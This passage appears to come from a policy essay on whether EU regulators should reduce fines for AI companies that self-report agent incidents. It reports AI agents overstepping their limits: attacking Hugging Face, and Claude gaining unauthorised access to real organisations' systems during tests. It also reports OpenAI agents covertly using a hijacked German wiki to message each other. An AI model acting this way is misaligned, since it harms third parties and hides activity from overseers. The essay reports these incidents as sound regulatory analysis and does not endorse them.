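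Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to go further and make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents and what the agents did. This would help outsiders check a company's account. It would also make engineers' instructions public, which could make engineers less willing to report a problem. An independent body that read the full records and published only the relevant parts would avoid most of that difficulty.

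### Companies that report themselves

AI companies face much the same choice as the engineer. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed.

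Both companies later gave documents to the AI Office voluntarily. Euronews reported that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

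Any fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but the Commission may not be able to impose one. The Act exempts research, and lawyers question whether it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

Anthropic's disclosure best illustrates the case for leniency. Suppose a company with yearly sales of $20 billion could face the maximum fine of $600 million, and outsiders have a one-in-20 chance of discovering an incident. The expected fine for staying silent is $30 million. If the company would be fined more than $30 million after disclosing, it has a financial reason to stay silent, although concealment might damage its reputation more than disclosure would. It would also have a reason not to search its records for incidents.

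Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Other developers may have had similar incidents and never looked for them. If the Commission fines the two companies that came forward, those developers may decide not to look.

But some disclosures deserve less credit. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts on it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. If regulators reduced the fine in such a case, companies could wait until someone else found an incident and still pay less.

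The wiki case also exposed a gap in the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that agents can behave in ways nobody intended without causing the kind of harm that triggers a reporting deadline in the code of practice. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. A clear deadline for such incidents would make it easier to tell whether a company reported promptly.

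Another objection to leniency is that both companies chose to test the models without some of the safeguards they use for the public, and other organisations suffered the consequences. A company that designs a test has much more control over the risk than an engineer who believes a plausible lie. Fines give companies a reason to invest in monitoring before something goes wrong, and waiving them completely would weaken that reason.

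A conditional reduction in fines seems better than a full waiver or no reduction. Like the US Environmental Protection Agency, the Commission could give the largest reductions to companies that find and promptly disclose their own violations, and impose larger fines for incidents that companies knew about and hid. Anthropic would have a good claim to a reduction because it searched its own records and published what it found within about a week. OpenAI would have a reasonable claim for the Hugging Face incident, although the victim had already announced the attack. Its claim for the wiki incident would be weak. The Commission could still investigate all three cases and require changes.

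Leniency for a company doesn't automatically protect its staff. When Anthropic cites a "blameless postmortem culture" in its disclosure, it is describing how it shares responsibility with the outside firm that helped run the tests, not making a promise to individual employees. A company under investigation may be tempted to blame whoever configured the test or approved the agent's access. The Commission could make part of any discount depend on the company protecting staff who reported their own part in the incident.
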